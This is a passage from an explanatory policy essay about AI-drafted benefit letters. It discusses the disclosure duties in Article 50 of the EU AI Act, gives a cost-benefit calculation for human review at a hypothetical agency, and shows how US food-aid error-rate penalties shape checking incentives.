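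Article 50 of the EU's AI Act is much narrower. Providers must design AI systems so that people know they are dealing with one, unless it is obvious. Organisations must also disclose that text is AI-generated if they publish it to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. A letter to Ana about her own benefit isn't published, so the duty to label text would not normally apply. Template letters and simple decision trees, whose rules people write in full, generally fall outside the Act's definition of AI.

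Disclosure is worth having, but experiments give little reason to think that a general label makes people check an answer. If a chatbot in an EU country told Ana that the exception lasts six months, Article 50 would ensure that she knew the answer came from a machine, while Finland's law would give her someone to ask.

### Cost, speed and harm

A check is worthwhile when the expected harm it prevents exceeds its cost. Suppose each check takes ten minutes of an official's time, which costs Westmark $6.67. Suppose also that 5% of letters are wrong and the official catches half of those. If a wrong termination letter costs the recipient five months of a $300 monthly benefit, or $1,500, each check prevents an average loss of $37.50. If a wrong letter about office hours costs someone a $5 bus fare, each check saves an average of 12.5 cents. On these assumptions, Westmark should check every letter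 whose errors would cost the recipient more than about $267, and a sample of the rest.

If each check delays a termination by two days, Westmark also pays about $20 more to each person whose benefit it was right to stop. The check is still worthwhile, and starting it earlier would avoid the delay. Delaying an award is worse, because the person waiting may need the money for food. Westmark could pay straightforward claims at once and check a sample afterwards, provided it doesn't pursue families for its own mistakes as though they had lied.

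In US food aid, the financial incentives favour checking before payment. From October 2027, states with a payment error rate of 6% or more will have to pay at least 5% of the cost of benefits. A state that issues $2 billion in benefits a year would owe at least $100 million, enough to pay for 15 million ten-minute checks at Westmark's rate. But the error rate comes from a sample of households that receive benefits, which leaves out families whose benefits have wrongly ended. A state could therefore spend heavily on lowering its error rate without checking any letters like Ana's.
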